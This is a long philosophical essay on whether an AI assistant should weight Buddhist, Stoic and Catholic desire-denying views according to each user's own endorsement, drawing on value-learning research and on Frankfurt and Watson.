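# How an AI should weigh desire-denying traditions by each person's own endorsement

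## Why an AI needs an account of desire, and why the account is disputed

Some religious and philosophical traditions hold that a person's desires have no authority over how that person should live. Many Buddhists, for example, regard craving as a source of suffering and aim to end it. By contrast, developers mostly train AI assistants to give people what they ask for. A system that acts on people's behalf therefore favors one side in a disagreement among the people it serves about the worth of desire, whether or not its developers intended this.

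Suppose that at six in the evening, two equally hungry people ask the same assistant, in the same words, to order them dinner. One is a monk in the Theravada tradition, the branch of Buddhism most common in Sri Lanka and mainland South-East Asia, and he has committed to not eating after noon. The other is a lay householder who has made no such commitment. An assistant that knows nothing else about them will order both dinners. An assistant that knows about the monk's commitment could order his dinner anyway, ask him about the commitment, or decline, and the right choice depends on how much his hunger should count.

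### Inferring what someone wants

Value learning means having an AI infer what people want or value from their words and behaviour, instead of giving it a fixed goal, so nobody has to write down everything people care about. But the same behaviour can fit many different wants. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that the standard methods assume people act effectively to get what they want, and gives an example where this assumption misleads. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. The AI cannot tell which from his choice alone, but prior information that Ben hates anchovies would give it evidence that he chose by mistake.

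The monk is a harder case than Ben, whose beliefs and wants are enough to explain the case of the can. The monk knows exactly what is in the dish, and he wants it. He differs from the householder in his view about whether that want should count, and a list of beliefs and wants has no obvious place for such a view.

The most common model of choice in machine learning shows what goes missing. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a long critique of how AI researchers use preferences. The probability that a person picks an option *c* grows exponentially with its expected utility:

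P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[U(*c*)])

Here U is a number for how strongly the person prefers an outcome, and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing their preferred outcome. Suppose the assistant watches both men for thirty evenings, and the householder asks for dinner on 27 of them and the monk on 3. With β set at 1, the householder's estimated utility for dinner is about 2.2 units above his utility for going without (the natural logarithm of 27/3), and the monk's is about 2.2 units below. By this estimate the monk dislikes evening food exactly as much as the householder likes it, though he is hungry every night. A novice who had given the same undertaking as the monk and broken it on 27 evenings would get the same estimate as the householder.

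Observing people for longer would not fix this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even with a bias towards simpler explanations, an AI cannot tell a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly from one who acts to frustrate them. Acting against one's own preferences is an odd idea to most people, but it is close to what someone does when they train to stop acting on craving.

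So the AI needs a desire model, which is an account of what a person's desires are and how far they determine what is good for that person. Behaviour alone cannot supply one. The two parts of the account are separate. On what desires are, *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on the welfare of AI systems, reports a distinction between a disposition to act to get something and a genuine attraction to it. The monk feels the attraction every evening but on most evenings lacks the disposition. Even after deciding which of these is the real desire, the AI must still decide how much reason it gives anyone to bring him dinner. On a desire-denying model, some or all of a person's desires give no reason to satisfy them, or give a reason not to.

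### The preference model and its critics

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, gives authority to people's preferences by default and aims to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist". It treats human behaviour as a more or less successful attempt to satisfy preferences, and serving a person as satisfying that person's preferences. They find it in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better.

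The preference model has serious philosophical support. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Daniel Haybron, who in 2008 described desire satisfaction as the dominant account of well-being among economists and philosophers over the past century or so. One argument for the account is that a single rule covers the whole of a good life: a thing benefits a person just in case the person desires it. Another comes from Peter Railton, who held in 1986 that whatever is good for a person must connect with what that person would find compelling, at least if rational and aware. Railton's condition protects the householder, because a ban on evening food that has no appeal for him can hardly be good for him merely because a monastery observes it. But the condition also protects the monk's fast, since the monk does find renunciation compelling, so it supports plain preference satisfaction less than it first appears to.

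The objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that matters most here is that "preference" has several meanings. It can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a judgment in its favour, all things considered. For the householder, all three agree. The monk would like dinner and is disposed to ask for it tonight, but he judges that he should not have it. An assistant instructed to satisfy his preference cannot know what to do until somebody specifies which of the three is meant.

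They also argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic. In their model, a person first evaluates the options under several different concepts, then puts those evaluations on a common scale as far as possible, and only then decides. Dinner might score well as nourishment and badly as fidelity to a discipline, and the monk may be unable to put the two on a common scale. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't help here, because it covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences deserve pursuit.

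They would hold a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant rather than to preference matching. Such an assistant recognises that a person's preferences often derive from values, and that those values can take priority over what the person has just requested. That seems about right for the monk. But they allow that preference matching is adequate for narrow tasks in which people readily trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries. Ordering dinner looks just as narrow, and for the householder it is, but for the monk it involves the way he has chosen to live. An assistant therefore cannot tell from the task alone whether preference matching is adequate.

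A natural fix is for the AI to serve what people would want if they knew more. De Font-Reaulx ends on this question, with a smoker who smokes only because he falsely believes it does little harm, and leaves open whether an AI should help him get cigarettes. The fix makes no difference to the monk, because he has no false beliefs about dinner. It may go much too far with the householder. If craving rests on a misperception, as Buddhists commonly hold, then the householder is misinformed, and an AI that served better-informed wants would have to keep dinner from him. People dispute whether that Buddhist insight counts as correct information.

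In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research should aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who write in their own names and not for their employers. They observe that preferences and well-being often diverge. Users may prefer flattery to truth, for example, or a quick answer to real understanding. They also list desire satisfaction as only one of four families of theories of well-being. The others locate well-being in happiness, in goods that count whether or not anyone wants them, or in the exercise of virtue. They mention Buddhist traditions separately, saying that these treat flourishing as liberation from craving and misperception.

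They advise treating the four as working together rather than choosing one, with virtue helping people reach goals and the goals bringing satisfaction and happiness. But for a hungry monk, satisfying the desire conflicts with living by the tradition. Their distinction between "consented guidance" and "technocratic imposition" is more useful. Under consented guidance, a user authorises a system to align immediate actions with the user's own higher-order goals; under technocratic imposition, somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Withholding dinner could be consented guidance for the monk, but not for the householder.

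At least one deployed assistant already considers more than a user's bare request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant Claude, and the company uses it in training. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude considers both "immediate desires and final goals". These terms can describe a man whose immediate desire is dinner and whose final goal is to be free of such desires, but they don't by themselves determine how much the desire still counts once he has that goal.

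A defender of the preference model can reply that it also accounts for the monk. The desire-based family, as Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, includes second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The monk wants dinner and also wants not to want it. If the second-order desire gets more weight, he fasts, and the assistant needs no opinion about Buddhism. This reply gives the right result for this evening, but it misdescribes how he sees his undertaking. He thinks it binds him whether or not he wants to keep it. A designer who treats the tradition's claim as one of the monk's preferences has already assumed that the claim is false.

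### Acting without knowing which model is right

An AI, or the people who build it, may reasonably be unsure which account of desire is right. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has a credence of perhaps 0.6 that it will rain. Philosophers extend the idea to ethics to describe moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters rather than about the facts. The monk's assistant can know every fact about the evening, including the monk's hunger and his undertaking, and still not know whether the hunger is a reason to feed him.

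The simplest course is to apply one desire model to everybody. An AI that adopts the preference model orders two dinners, and one that adopts a thoroughgoing desire-denying model orders none. This makes the AI predictable, but the model it uses may well be wrong. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) summarises Kyle Bogosian's 2017 argument that where people disagree widely about ethical theories, a judgment based on any one of them is statistically unlikely to be right. The same argument applies to desire models. A developer who picks one imposes the risk of error on other people, most of whom never agreed to it.

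Alternatively, the AI can mix the models and apply the same mixture to everybody. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) was an early attempt to combine several human ethical views in one agent. A common way to set the proportions is by how many people hold each view. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) explain that if half a population judges actions by rules and half by consequences, each theory gets a credence of 0.5. The AI then scores each action under every theory, multiplies each score by that theory's credence, and picks the action with the highest total. Credence here means the share of people who hold a view, whereas it usually means how likely the view is to be true.

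RLHF produces something similar without anyone planning it. Developers pool the choices of many labellers, few of whom are likely to be monks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a finding that this pooling is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking.

A common mixture fails both diners. Where only a small minority endorses renunciation, the mixture stays close to the ordinary preference model, so the monk gets dinner even though he endorses renunciation. The householder gets dinner too, but the scoring pushes him slightly towards going without, based on a view he has never accepted. Raising the minority's share would help the monk only by pushing the householder harder.

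Szabo and Modgil let the weight given to each moral theory vary with the situation, but not with the person. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can reach either a room of scarce insulin or a room with an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in judging by consequences and 0.4 in following rules. Because it cannot reliably predict what saving the insulin would achieve, they cut the credence in consequences for that option to 0.13 or 0.2, depending on the method of adjustment, and leave it at 0.6 for saving the patient. They prove that when weights differ between the options in a single choice, an option can win even though every theory ranks it below its rival. Weights that differed between people, but stayed fixed across each person's own options, would avoid this problem in a decision that concerned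 only one person.

The remaining option, and the proposal at issue, is to let the mixture vary with what each person endorses. When an AI makes decisions on someone's behalf, it would give a desire-denying model substantial weight if that person accepts the tradition behind it as the standard for their life, and little or none if they do not. The monk's undertaking would then count heavily against ordering his dinner, while the AI would order the householder's dinner as usual.

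Related work comes close to weighing desire-denying traditions by each person's own endorsement, but does not quite do so. *MET* (2026), on moral reasoning across languages, gives a language model five ways of handling moral uncertainty, from committing to the most defensible framework to maximising expected value, but none makes the answer depend on whose life the decision concerns. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank moral theories, with higher-ranked theories taking priority. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Buddhist ideas to the machine's own workings, for instance through a "mindfulness module" that checks for stray subgoals. Szabo and Modgil again come closest. They also announce cases in which an individual's own credences guide an AI's decisions on the spot, so the use of personal credences is not new.

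Searches of one large preprint archive found no paper that sets out the whole proposal, which ties the weight of a desire-denying model to each person's endorsement of it, though philosophy journals or online forums may contain one. The proposal is best understood as a combination of ideas from three areas of research. Research on moral uncertainty provides ways to weigh rival views. Research on well-being policy examines what standard of a good life a government may use for citizens who disagree, which bears on whose standard should apply. Research on changing preferences covers what happens when a person's standard shifts.

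The proposal calls its weights credences, but the name fits awkwardly because a credence is a degree of belief. If craving causes suffering, it presumably does so in the householder as much as in the monk, and the monk's commitment to the tradition is only weak evidence of whether it does. A number that rises because a person has accepted a tradition seems closer to a share of influence, from 0 to 1, over decisions made for that person. "Person-relative weight" is a more cautious name.

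## What traditions that reject desire claim, and about whom

Before an AI can give a desire-denying model any weight, someone has to specify what the model implies about particular desires. "Desire has no authority" is too vague, because a Buddhist monk wants liberation, a Stoic wants to act well and a Catholic nun wants to be close to God, and their teachers don't ask them to give up these desires. A designer needs to know which desires a tradition denies authority, what follows when someone has one of them anyway, and whether the claim applies to everyone or only to people who have adopted it.

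### Buddhism: craving and the wish to act

The Buddha explained suffering in his first discourse, given to five monks near Varanasi. In Piyadassi Thera's translation of the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, published by Access to Insight, he states four "noble truths". The first lists what counts as suffering, and the second traces suffering to craving for sense pleasure, existence or non-existence. The word for craving in Pali, the language of the Theravada scriptures, is *taṇhā*, which literally means thirst. The third truth is that suffering ends when craving ends completely, and the fourth is that the way to end it is a training called the Noble Eightfold Path. He also attaches a task to each truth, and the task for the second is to eradicate craving, not merely to limit it.

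None of this is an instruction to thwart people. The Buddha's list of sufferings includes not getting what one wants, so by his account a hungry man suffers when his assistant refuses to order dinner, and the refusal doesn't stop his craving. The Buddha also opens the discourse by telling the monks to avoid two extremes, indulgence in sense pleasures and self-mortification, which he calls painful and unprofitable.

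Buddhist training still depends on a kind of wanting, which modern teachers often call *chanda*, the wish to act or to achieve something. Theravada psychology treats chanda as neutral in itself. It is wholesome in a monk who is eager to meditate and unwholesome when it comes with greed.

In Access to Insight's *Brahmana Sutta*, a brahmin named Unnabha asks Ananda, the Buddha's attendant, what the monks' way of life is for. Ananda answers that its aim is to abandon desire, and that monks do this partly through concentration founded on desire. Unnabha objects that nobody can abandon desire by means of desire, so the path would never end. Ananda gets Unnabha to agree that he had wanted to come to the park and that this desire subsided once he arrived. Ananda says that an arahant, a person who has reached full liberation, likewise stops desiring liberation on reaching it.

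The comparison is incomplete. Eating dinner also makes the desire for dinner subside, but the desire returns by the next evening. Liberation differs because, as Ananda describes it, the arahant has destroyed whatever would make the desire return. So a desire can serve as a means to liberation if satisfying it helps to end craving, and very little of what people ask an assistant for would do that.

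The Pali words for desire also overlap more than modern teachers sometimes suggest. A translator's note in the *Samyutta Nikaya*, which contains this exchange, explains that the desire Ananda wants to abandon is itself chanda, in the sense of taṇhā. In another discourse, *The Nun*, Ananda describes a monk who relies on craving to abandon craving. The monk hears that someone else has won release, hopes to win it too, and later gives up the craving. A designer who sorted desires by their Pali names would therefore make mistakes, because the name matters less than what a desire is for and where acting on it leads.

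In *The Nun*, Ananda says a monk may eat to keep his body going, to end hunger and to support his practice, but not playfully, for intoxication, to put on bulk or to look better. He also finds a use for conceit, when a monk hears of another's success and thinks "then why not me?", but none for sex. Tan's *Bhikkhuni Sutta*, an annotated translation of the same discourse, quotes a note that makes the same distinction: food, craving and conceit can serve the goal if a monastic handles them skilfully, but sexuality cannot. So the monk's hunger has some standing, at least during the hours when he may eat, but Ananda gives no authority to the wish to eat for fun.

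Renunciation (*nekkhamma*) is the practice of giving up desire, and it includes both leaving household life and training the mind. In the Pali scriptures, the Buddha recalls that before his awakening he sorted his thoughts into two groups. He abandoned thoughts of sensuality, ill will and harm, and cultivated thoughts of renunciation, goodwill and harmlessness. A monk who gives up an evening meal but keeps imagining it has therefore only partly renounced it. Buddhist teachers commonly describe renunciation as giving up a coarse pleasure for a better happiness, which helps explain why people choose it.

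### Stoicism: indifferents and assent

Zeno of Citium founded Stoicism in Athens around 300 BC. The Stoic view of desire follows from an account of what is good. Much of the evidence for early Stoic ethics comes from Diogenes Laertius, a later biographer. His *Vitae philosophorum* (ed. R. D. Hicks, 1925) reports that Stoics counted only virtues such as prudence, justice, courage and temperance as good, and only their opposites as evil. They called everything else indifferent, including life, health, pleasure and wealth, as well as death, disease, pain and poverty.

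The Stoics argue that just as a hot thing warms and does not chill, a good thing benefits and does not injure. They claim that wealth and health benefit people no more than they injure them, and conclude that neither is a good. This sets a very high standard, because a good thing must never injure. Most people call health good because it usually helps, and anyone who accepts that lower standard can reject the argument's first premise.

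Stoics ranked the things they called "indifferent". They classed life, health, skill and wealth as "preferred", meaning that these have positive value, and disease and poverty as "rejected". Stoic Breviary's *The Death of Marcus Aurelius* (2024) reprints the passage that contains the full lists. In that passage, one kind of value is an appraiser's rate of exchange, as when wheat trades for barley plus a mule. A Stoic can therefore rank dinner above hunger, but on this account dinner gets its value from what it does for his health and strength, and his wanting it adds no value.

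According to Diogenes Laertius, Zeno's pupil Ariston of Chios recognised no distinctions at all among indifferent things. He compared the wise man to a good actor, who plays his part well whether he is cast as Agamemnon, the Greek commander at Troy, or Thersites, a common soldier.

The Stoic training of desire works through assent. When something strikes a person as good or bad, such as the thought that dinner would be good, Stoics call this an impression. The mind can withhold its assent, and desire follows only if it assents. Epictetus, who taught around AD 100, trained his students to ask, before assenting, whether the impression concerns something in their power. If it doesn't, he advises in Perseids' *The Handbook*, they should be ready to say that it is nothing to them. He reasons that whoever desires a thing demands to get it, so a person who desires what luck can withhold risks disappointment.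 Likewise, someone who shuns sickness, death and poverty will be wretched, because nobody can be sure of avoiding them.

Epictetus is stricter with beginners, whom he tells to "totally suppress desire" for the present (*The Enchiridion of Epictetus*, translated by Carter, 1758). Desiring things outside their control leads to disappointment, and they do not yet have any of the things within their control that would be "laudable to desire". The ban is a stage in their training, and Epictetus expects worthier desires to follow it. In the meantime they still pursue and avoid things, but lightly and with reservation, so a student can order dinner if he accepts that he may not get it.

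Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), distinguishes rejecting a desire from two conditions that are easily mistaken for it. A resigned person still wants things but has learned, from repeated failure or attacks on their self-esteem, that their wants give nobody a reason to act. A person with sour grapes decides that what they can't have was never worth having. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the period when Stoicism and Epicureanism arose, people drop a desire because holding it was making them unhappy, and they need not form any false belief about its object. He adds that Stoics went on acting and striving, and found their success in acting well. But Breakey's category covers only part of the Stoic view, because it concerns desires that a person is unlikely to satisfy. Stoics also deny that easily obtained things, such as dinner,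 are goods.

### Christianity: poverty, chastity and obedience

Christian ascetics renounce much, but the Catholic account of why they do so treats most ordinary desires as acceptable. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gives the standard version in *Whether certain definite counsels are fittingly proposed in the New Law*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. He distinguishes commandments, which are obligatory, from counsels, which a person is free to follow or not. The three general counsels are poverty, which means renouncing riches; chastity, which means renouncing carnal pleasures; and obedience, which means renouncing what Aquinas, after the First Letter of John, calls the "pride of life".

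Aquinas holds that the more people cling to worldly things, the further they withdraw from spiritual goods. Someone who makes worldly things the whole purpose of life loses the spiritual goods entirely, and the commandments exist to prevent that. He thinks a person who owns a house and marries can still reach eternal happiness, but that giving these things up gets a person there sooner.

In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, which the University of Notre Dame provides in translation, Aquinas explains how poverty, chastity and obedience free the mind for God. People worry mostly about themselves, their families and their possessions. Poverty removes worry about possessions, chastity removes worry about a wife and children, and obedience removes even worry about oneself, because a superior now decides what one is to do. Aquinas adds that these counsels are not themselves perfection. They are also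 a sign that the mind is already turning to God, since a person who loves one thing intensely lets the rest go. Asceticism of this kind therefore depends on an exceptionally strong desire. Aquinas's example is the merchant in the Gospel who sells everything he has to buy one pearl.

The desires that lose their authority are therefore those to own things, to marry and have sex, and to have one's own way, none of which is wicked. According to the US bishops' conference edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the precepts remove what is incompatible with charity, the love of God and neighbour, while the counsels remove what might hinder charity's growth even if it is not contrary to charity. Aquinas also gives natural inclination a place in morality. The paper *Vocation to Love* quotes him as including in natural law everything people are naturally inclined to.

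Unlike poverty and chastity, obedience doesn't rule out any particular object of desire. A friar who wants to study may well end up studying, but he has given up the right to do so just because he wants to.

### Three kinds of verdict

A desire model's verdict is the score it gives an option for a particular person. The preference model raises the score of whatever the person wants. Desire-denying models depart from it in three ways, which have quite different consequences for an AI.

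On some models, most clearly Ariston's, a desire counts for nothing. Suppose one of his followers wants a pay rise. Ariston would treat both the money and the desire for it as indifferent, so neither would give anyone a reason to grant or refuse the rise. The same would be true if the follower wanted to stay poor.

A desire can also count against an option that would satisfy it and would otherwise be fine. In *The Nun*, a nun sends Ananda word that she is severely ill and would like him to visit. The traditional commentary, as Tan reports it, explains that she was in love with him. Visiting a sick nun is a kindness, and Ananda agrees to come, but because she desired him, she should not have sought the visit. After he has spoken, she confesses to a transgression.

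Finally, a tradition may claim that something else counts instead of desire, such as liberation, virtue or God's will. Suppose a friar loves gardening, and his superior sends him to work in the garden. On this view, he should go because he has vowed to obey. He would be just as bound to go if he hated gardening, so it is a coincidence that he gets what he wants.

A designer who confuses indifference to desire with opposition to it will get the wrong result when an AI mixes models. Suppose the preference model scores dinner ten points above going without, and the AI mixes in a second model that gives hunger no value and scores the two options equally. At equal weights, dinner leads by five points. With nine tenths of the weight on the second model, it still leads by one. The lead disappears only if the preference model gets no weight, so an AI whose designer coded renunciation as indifference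 would order the monk's dinner almost regardless of how much weight his tradition received. To reverse the choice, the desire-denying model must score dinner below going without, whether because of the craving or for some other reason.

The monk may eat to end his hunger at the right time of day, though craving for the taste counts against the meal. The rule against evening food depends on neither hunger nor craving. In the *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, the code of monastic discipline with its commentary, the forbidden period runs from noon until sunrise, and each mouthful is a separate offence, even if the monk wrongly believes it is still morning. The commentary allows exceptions for certain foods and medicines when there is a reason to take them, and a craving for supper is presumably not such a reason. At six in the evening, then, he abstains mainly because of the training he has undertaken,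 and a model of his tradition that included only a low opinion of hunger would omit that training.

### Who the claims are about

The Buddha addresses his warning about the two extremes to people who have left household life, but he does not limit the truths that follow to them. Birth, ageing, sickness and death come to everyone, and in the Second Noble Truth he traces suffering to craving without specifying whose. That truth therefore covers householders too.

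The Stoic account of the good is just as general. According to Diogenes Laertius, Zeno defined the goal of life as living in agreement with nature, and Chrysippus, a later head of the school, defended this by arguing that individual natures are parts of the nature of the whole universe. This includes the natures of people who have never heard of Stoicism. The Stoics also explained why so many people disagreed with them. Diogenes says they believed that rational beings go wrong because external pursuits deceive them or because of the company they keep. The householder's sincere belief that dinner is good would then be a mistake that Stoics expect him to make. This makes their theory hard to refute by pointing to what people value, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

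Monastic rules apply to far fewer people. In the *Vinayapiṭaka*, the rule on evening meals began with seventeen monks who went to a mountain-top festival near Rajagaha. Lay people gave them food there, and they took it back to the monastery. Other monks complained that they were eating at the wrong time. The Buddha rebuked the seventeen and laid down a rule for "whatever monk" does the same. Nobody in the story blames the lay people, who supplied the food and may well have been eating it themselves.

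A monk can also stop being bound by a rule. The first rule in Access to Insight's *Bhikkhu Pāṭimokkha*, the list of monks' rules, forbids sexual intercourse to a monk who has not "renounced the training", which presupposes that he could renounce it. The introduction to another online edition of the *Bhikkhu Pāṭimokkha* gives a reason for having rules that has little to do with craving. Monks live in a community that depends on lay support, and communities need rules to function peacefully. On that view, some of a monk's duties follow from living with other monks and would make no sense for a layman living at home.

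Buddhist texts give lay followers separate rules. In *Dhammika*, a lay follower asks the Buddha how a good disciple should act, whether at home or in the homeless life. The Buddha answers that monks should subdue their desire for sights, sounds, tastes, smells and touch, and go out for alms only at the right time. Householders should not kill, steal, lie or drink, and should be celibate or, if they can't manage that, at least not sleep with other men's wives. He says the rules differ because people with property cannot manage the whole of the monks' practice.

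He also describes an intermediate case, in which lay followers take on further restraints, including not eating at night, on observance days set by the phases of the moon. A Buddhist householder who keeps these days therefore commits to the monk's evening fast for a few nights each month. An assistant that only distinguished monks from everyone else would order him dinner on nights when he is fasting.

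Catholics draw a similar line between precepts and counsels. When a rich young man in the Gospel of Matthew asks how to gain eternal life, Jesus first tells him to keep the commandments. Jesus then says that if the man wants to be perfect, he should sell what he has and give to the poor. The *Catechism* treats this counsel of poverty as a second reply, added to the first. It presents the counsels as something Christ proposes to every disciple, but only those who freely enter consecrated life take on the obligation to practise them. Aquinas also allows for temporary practice, counting a man who abstains from sex for a fixed period in order to pray as following the counsel of chastity in that case.

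Catholic writers disagree somewhat about who the counsels are recommended for. Aquinas considers the objection that the same things do not suit everybody, and answers that the counsels "considered in themselves, are expedient to all", though some people are not disposed to follow them. Catholic Bridge's *Christian Moral Principles* presents a life according to the counsels as one good option among others, and not appropriate for all Christians. On that view, an AI that ignored the counsels when dealing with a married Catholic would understand her religion correctly. On Aquinas's view, it would omit advice that is good for her in principle, though she would do no wrong by declining it.

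### Rules fit the limit better than diagnoses do

An AI that gives a desire-denying model weight only for the tradition's adherents treats the model like a monastic rule. This works well for the rules themselves, which the traditions already restrict to volunteers. It works less well for the claim behind the rules, that craving is harmful. The Buddha excuses householders from the monks' practice on the grounds that they could not manage it, and does not suggest that craving is harmless to them.

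The gap hardly matters when the householder wants dinner, because no rule forbids him to eat and refusing him would cause the kind of suffering that the Buddha lists. It matters more when an assistant can change what people want. Suppose that every evening the assistant suggests a dessert the householder hadn't thought of, until he looks forward to it all afternoon. He has broken no rule, and the preference model counts one more satisfied desire. But if the Second Noble Truth is correct, the assistant has been giving him a new source of suffering. The AI doesn't count that harm, because it gives the Buddhist model zero weight in his case. It would count the same suggestion as a harm to a lay Buddhist who endorses the teaching, although the teaching applies to both men. This leaves open whether weights that differ between people make sense for a claim about everyone, and whether they are fair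 to the tradition.

Stoicism fits the limit worst of the three traditions. It has exercises for students but nothing much like a monk's rule or a friar's vow, so little of it applies only to people who have committed to it. A Stoic who asks an assistant to treat wealth as indifferent for him does so because he thinks wealth is indifferent for everyone.

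## What it is to endorse a tradition

The proposal depends largely on who counts as endorsing a tradition. If the threshold is low, an assistant would discount the desires of people who merely grew up around a tradition, while a very high threshold would exclude even most monks. Endorsement here means a person's own considered acceptance of a tradition as the standard for their life. It is easy to confuse with wanting what the tradition offers, believing its doctrines, belonging to its community or obeying its rules.

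### Wanting, believing, belonging and obeying

An executive might envy the calm of the monks she has met. She wishes she craved less and books a retreat every spring, though she would give up the retreats for a pill that worked as well. She wants something that renunciation might bring her, but she hasn't accepted that anything besides her wants should decide how she lives.

A person can believe what a tradition teaches without endorsing it. A scholar of Buddhism, for example, may be convinced after years of study that craving causes suffering, as the Buddha taught, and still decide that marriage, ambition and good restaurants are worth the suffering. If belief were enough for endorsement, an assistant would have to treat the scholar's desire for a good dinner as it would treat a monk's, and the scholar would be right to object.

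Membership in a tradition is weaker evidence of endorsement than belief in its teachings. For example, a man whose parents had him baptised may marry in church and tick "Catholic" on every form without ever asking how the counsel of poverty applies to him.

Obedience is hard to tell apart from endorsement because both can produce the same conduct. Suppose a nineteen-year-old enters a monastery because his father insists. He stays and keeps every rule, including the evening fast, because leaving would shame his family. An assistant that inferred what he wants from thirty evenings of behaviour could not distinguish him from a monk who chose the life.

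A person can endorse a tradition without always wanting to follow it and without belonging to a group that practices it. A monk can endorse a fast even on evenings when he would rather not keep it, and someone who has read Epictetus alone in a library can endorse Stoicism without joining anything.

The executive lacks a standard by which to judge her desires. In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. A hungry man who puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat is evaluating weakly, because he is only arranging his desires to satisfy more of them. In strong evaluation, a person ranks desires as noble or base, worthy or unworthy, and the fact that he wants something is not enough to make it good. He refuses to run away because running away is cowardly, even if it would not keep him from anything else he wants.

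Two people might therefore skip dinner for different reasons. One sleeps better on an empty stomach and will happily make an exception for a birthday. The other thinks eating from craving has no place in the life he has taken up. Only the second person has a standard that an assistant could apply to his hunger.

### Frankfurt on taking sides among desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of how a person can side with one of their own desires against another. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires to do something, such as eat, from second-order desires, which are about the person's own desires. In his terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act, and they have a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be their will.

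Not every second-order desire is a volition. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to move him, and he may even make sure that he can't act on it. A novelist writing about a monastery might likewise want to feel the pull of renunciation without wanting to act on it, and she would not want an assistant to act on it for her by, for example, cancelling her dinners.

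Frankfurt then compares two addicts who both take the drug whenever the craving comes. One hates his addiction and fights the craving every time. He can say with some truth that it moved him against his will, because he had sided with his desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls this siding "identification". The other addict may also feel torn, but he has no view about which desire he should act on, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". A novice who breaks his fast on 27 evenings out of 30 could resemble either man, so we can't tell from that count whether he has sided with his desire to fast.

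Frankfurt's notion of identification is close to endorsement but less demanding. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, whereas endorsement requires such thought.

A deeper difficulty is explaining why a second-order volition should have any authority over the desire it concerns. Gary Watson points out in *Free Agency* (1975) that these volitions are themselves just desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without giving any of them special authority, and a person might not care which of his second-order desires wins.

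Suppose a monk wants dinner but also wants not to act on that desire. On a bad night, he may want to be rid of the second desire too. If the higher desire always prevails, he should then eat, at least until he forms a still higher desire to keep the second one. Ranking desires by level doesn't determine where this should stop.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a decisive commitment could end it. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly dismiss the question of whether he wants to want this. Watson objects that this answer is either arbitrary or concedes that the commitment matters rather than the order of the desires. He seems to be right, because a person can't usually remove a doubt by deciding that none remains. Frankfurt himself mentions fatigue as one of the things that stop people from forming ever higher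 desires.

Even a successful stop would not give the monk what he needs, because his renunciation would still rest on a desire, although one he had made his own. Ananda could accept that desire leads a monk to follow the path. But if desires have no authority, the monk's desire for the path can't be what makes it right.

### Watson on valuing

Watson instead separates desiring something from valuing it, which means thinking it good. He gives the example of a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player wants to injure his opponent but assigns the injury no value at all, not even a value that other considerations outweigh.

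On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, define a good and defensible life. They can have the same object as other wants but differ in their source. Someone may want to eat because he is hungry, because eating is pleasant, or because he judges that his body needs food. The monk's late-morning meal and the householder's dinner can look the same, but the monk may eat mainly for the last reason.

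Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One, a celibate, sees something good in sex but gives it up because he judges that abstinence will make his life more fulfilling. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, so he sees no loss in abstaining. Both could endorse the same rule of chastity, but an assistant would need a different desire model for each. The celibate's model is much closer to Aquinas's.

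Watson allows that the second man's desire still gives him a reason to get rid of it, since an unsatisfied desire can be painful. He could do that by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower. Similarly, the monk's hunger at six in the evening can give an assistant a reason to help him, perhaps by suggesting something his rule permits, without giving the assistant a reason to order the curry he is craving.

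Of the two accounts, only Watson's lets the monk endorse renunciation without relying on the authority of desire. The monk judges that a life without craving is better, and this judgment gives him a reason to fast. It also produces a desire to fast, because Watson holds that valuing something partly consists in wanting it in the right circumstances, but that desire gets its authority from the judgment. The monk's reasons for fasting are also his reasons for wanting to act on that desire.

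A critic can ask what gives the monk's judgment its authority, which restarts the regress. Watson's best reply is that a person can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of others he keeps, so if he rejected them all he would have no standpoint from which to choose. This doesn't show that the monk's values are correct, but an assistant acting for him needs to know which values are his, and it can know that while unsure whether they are correct.

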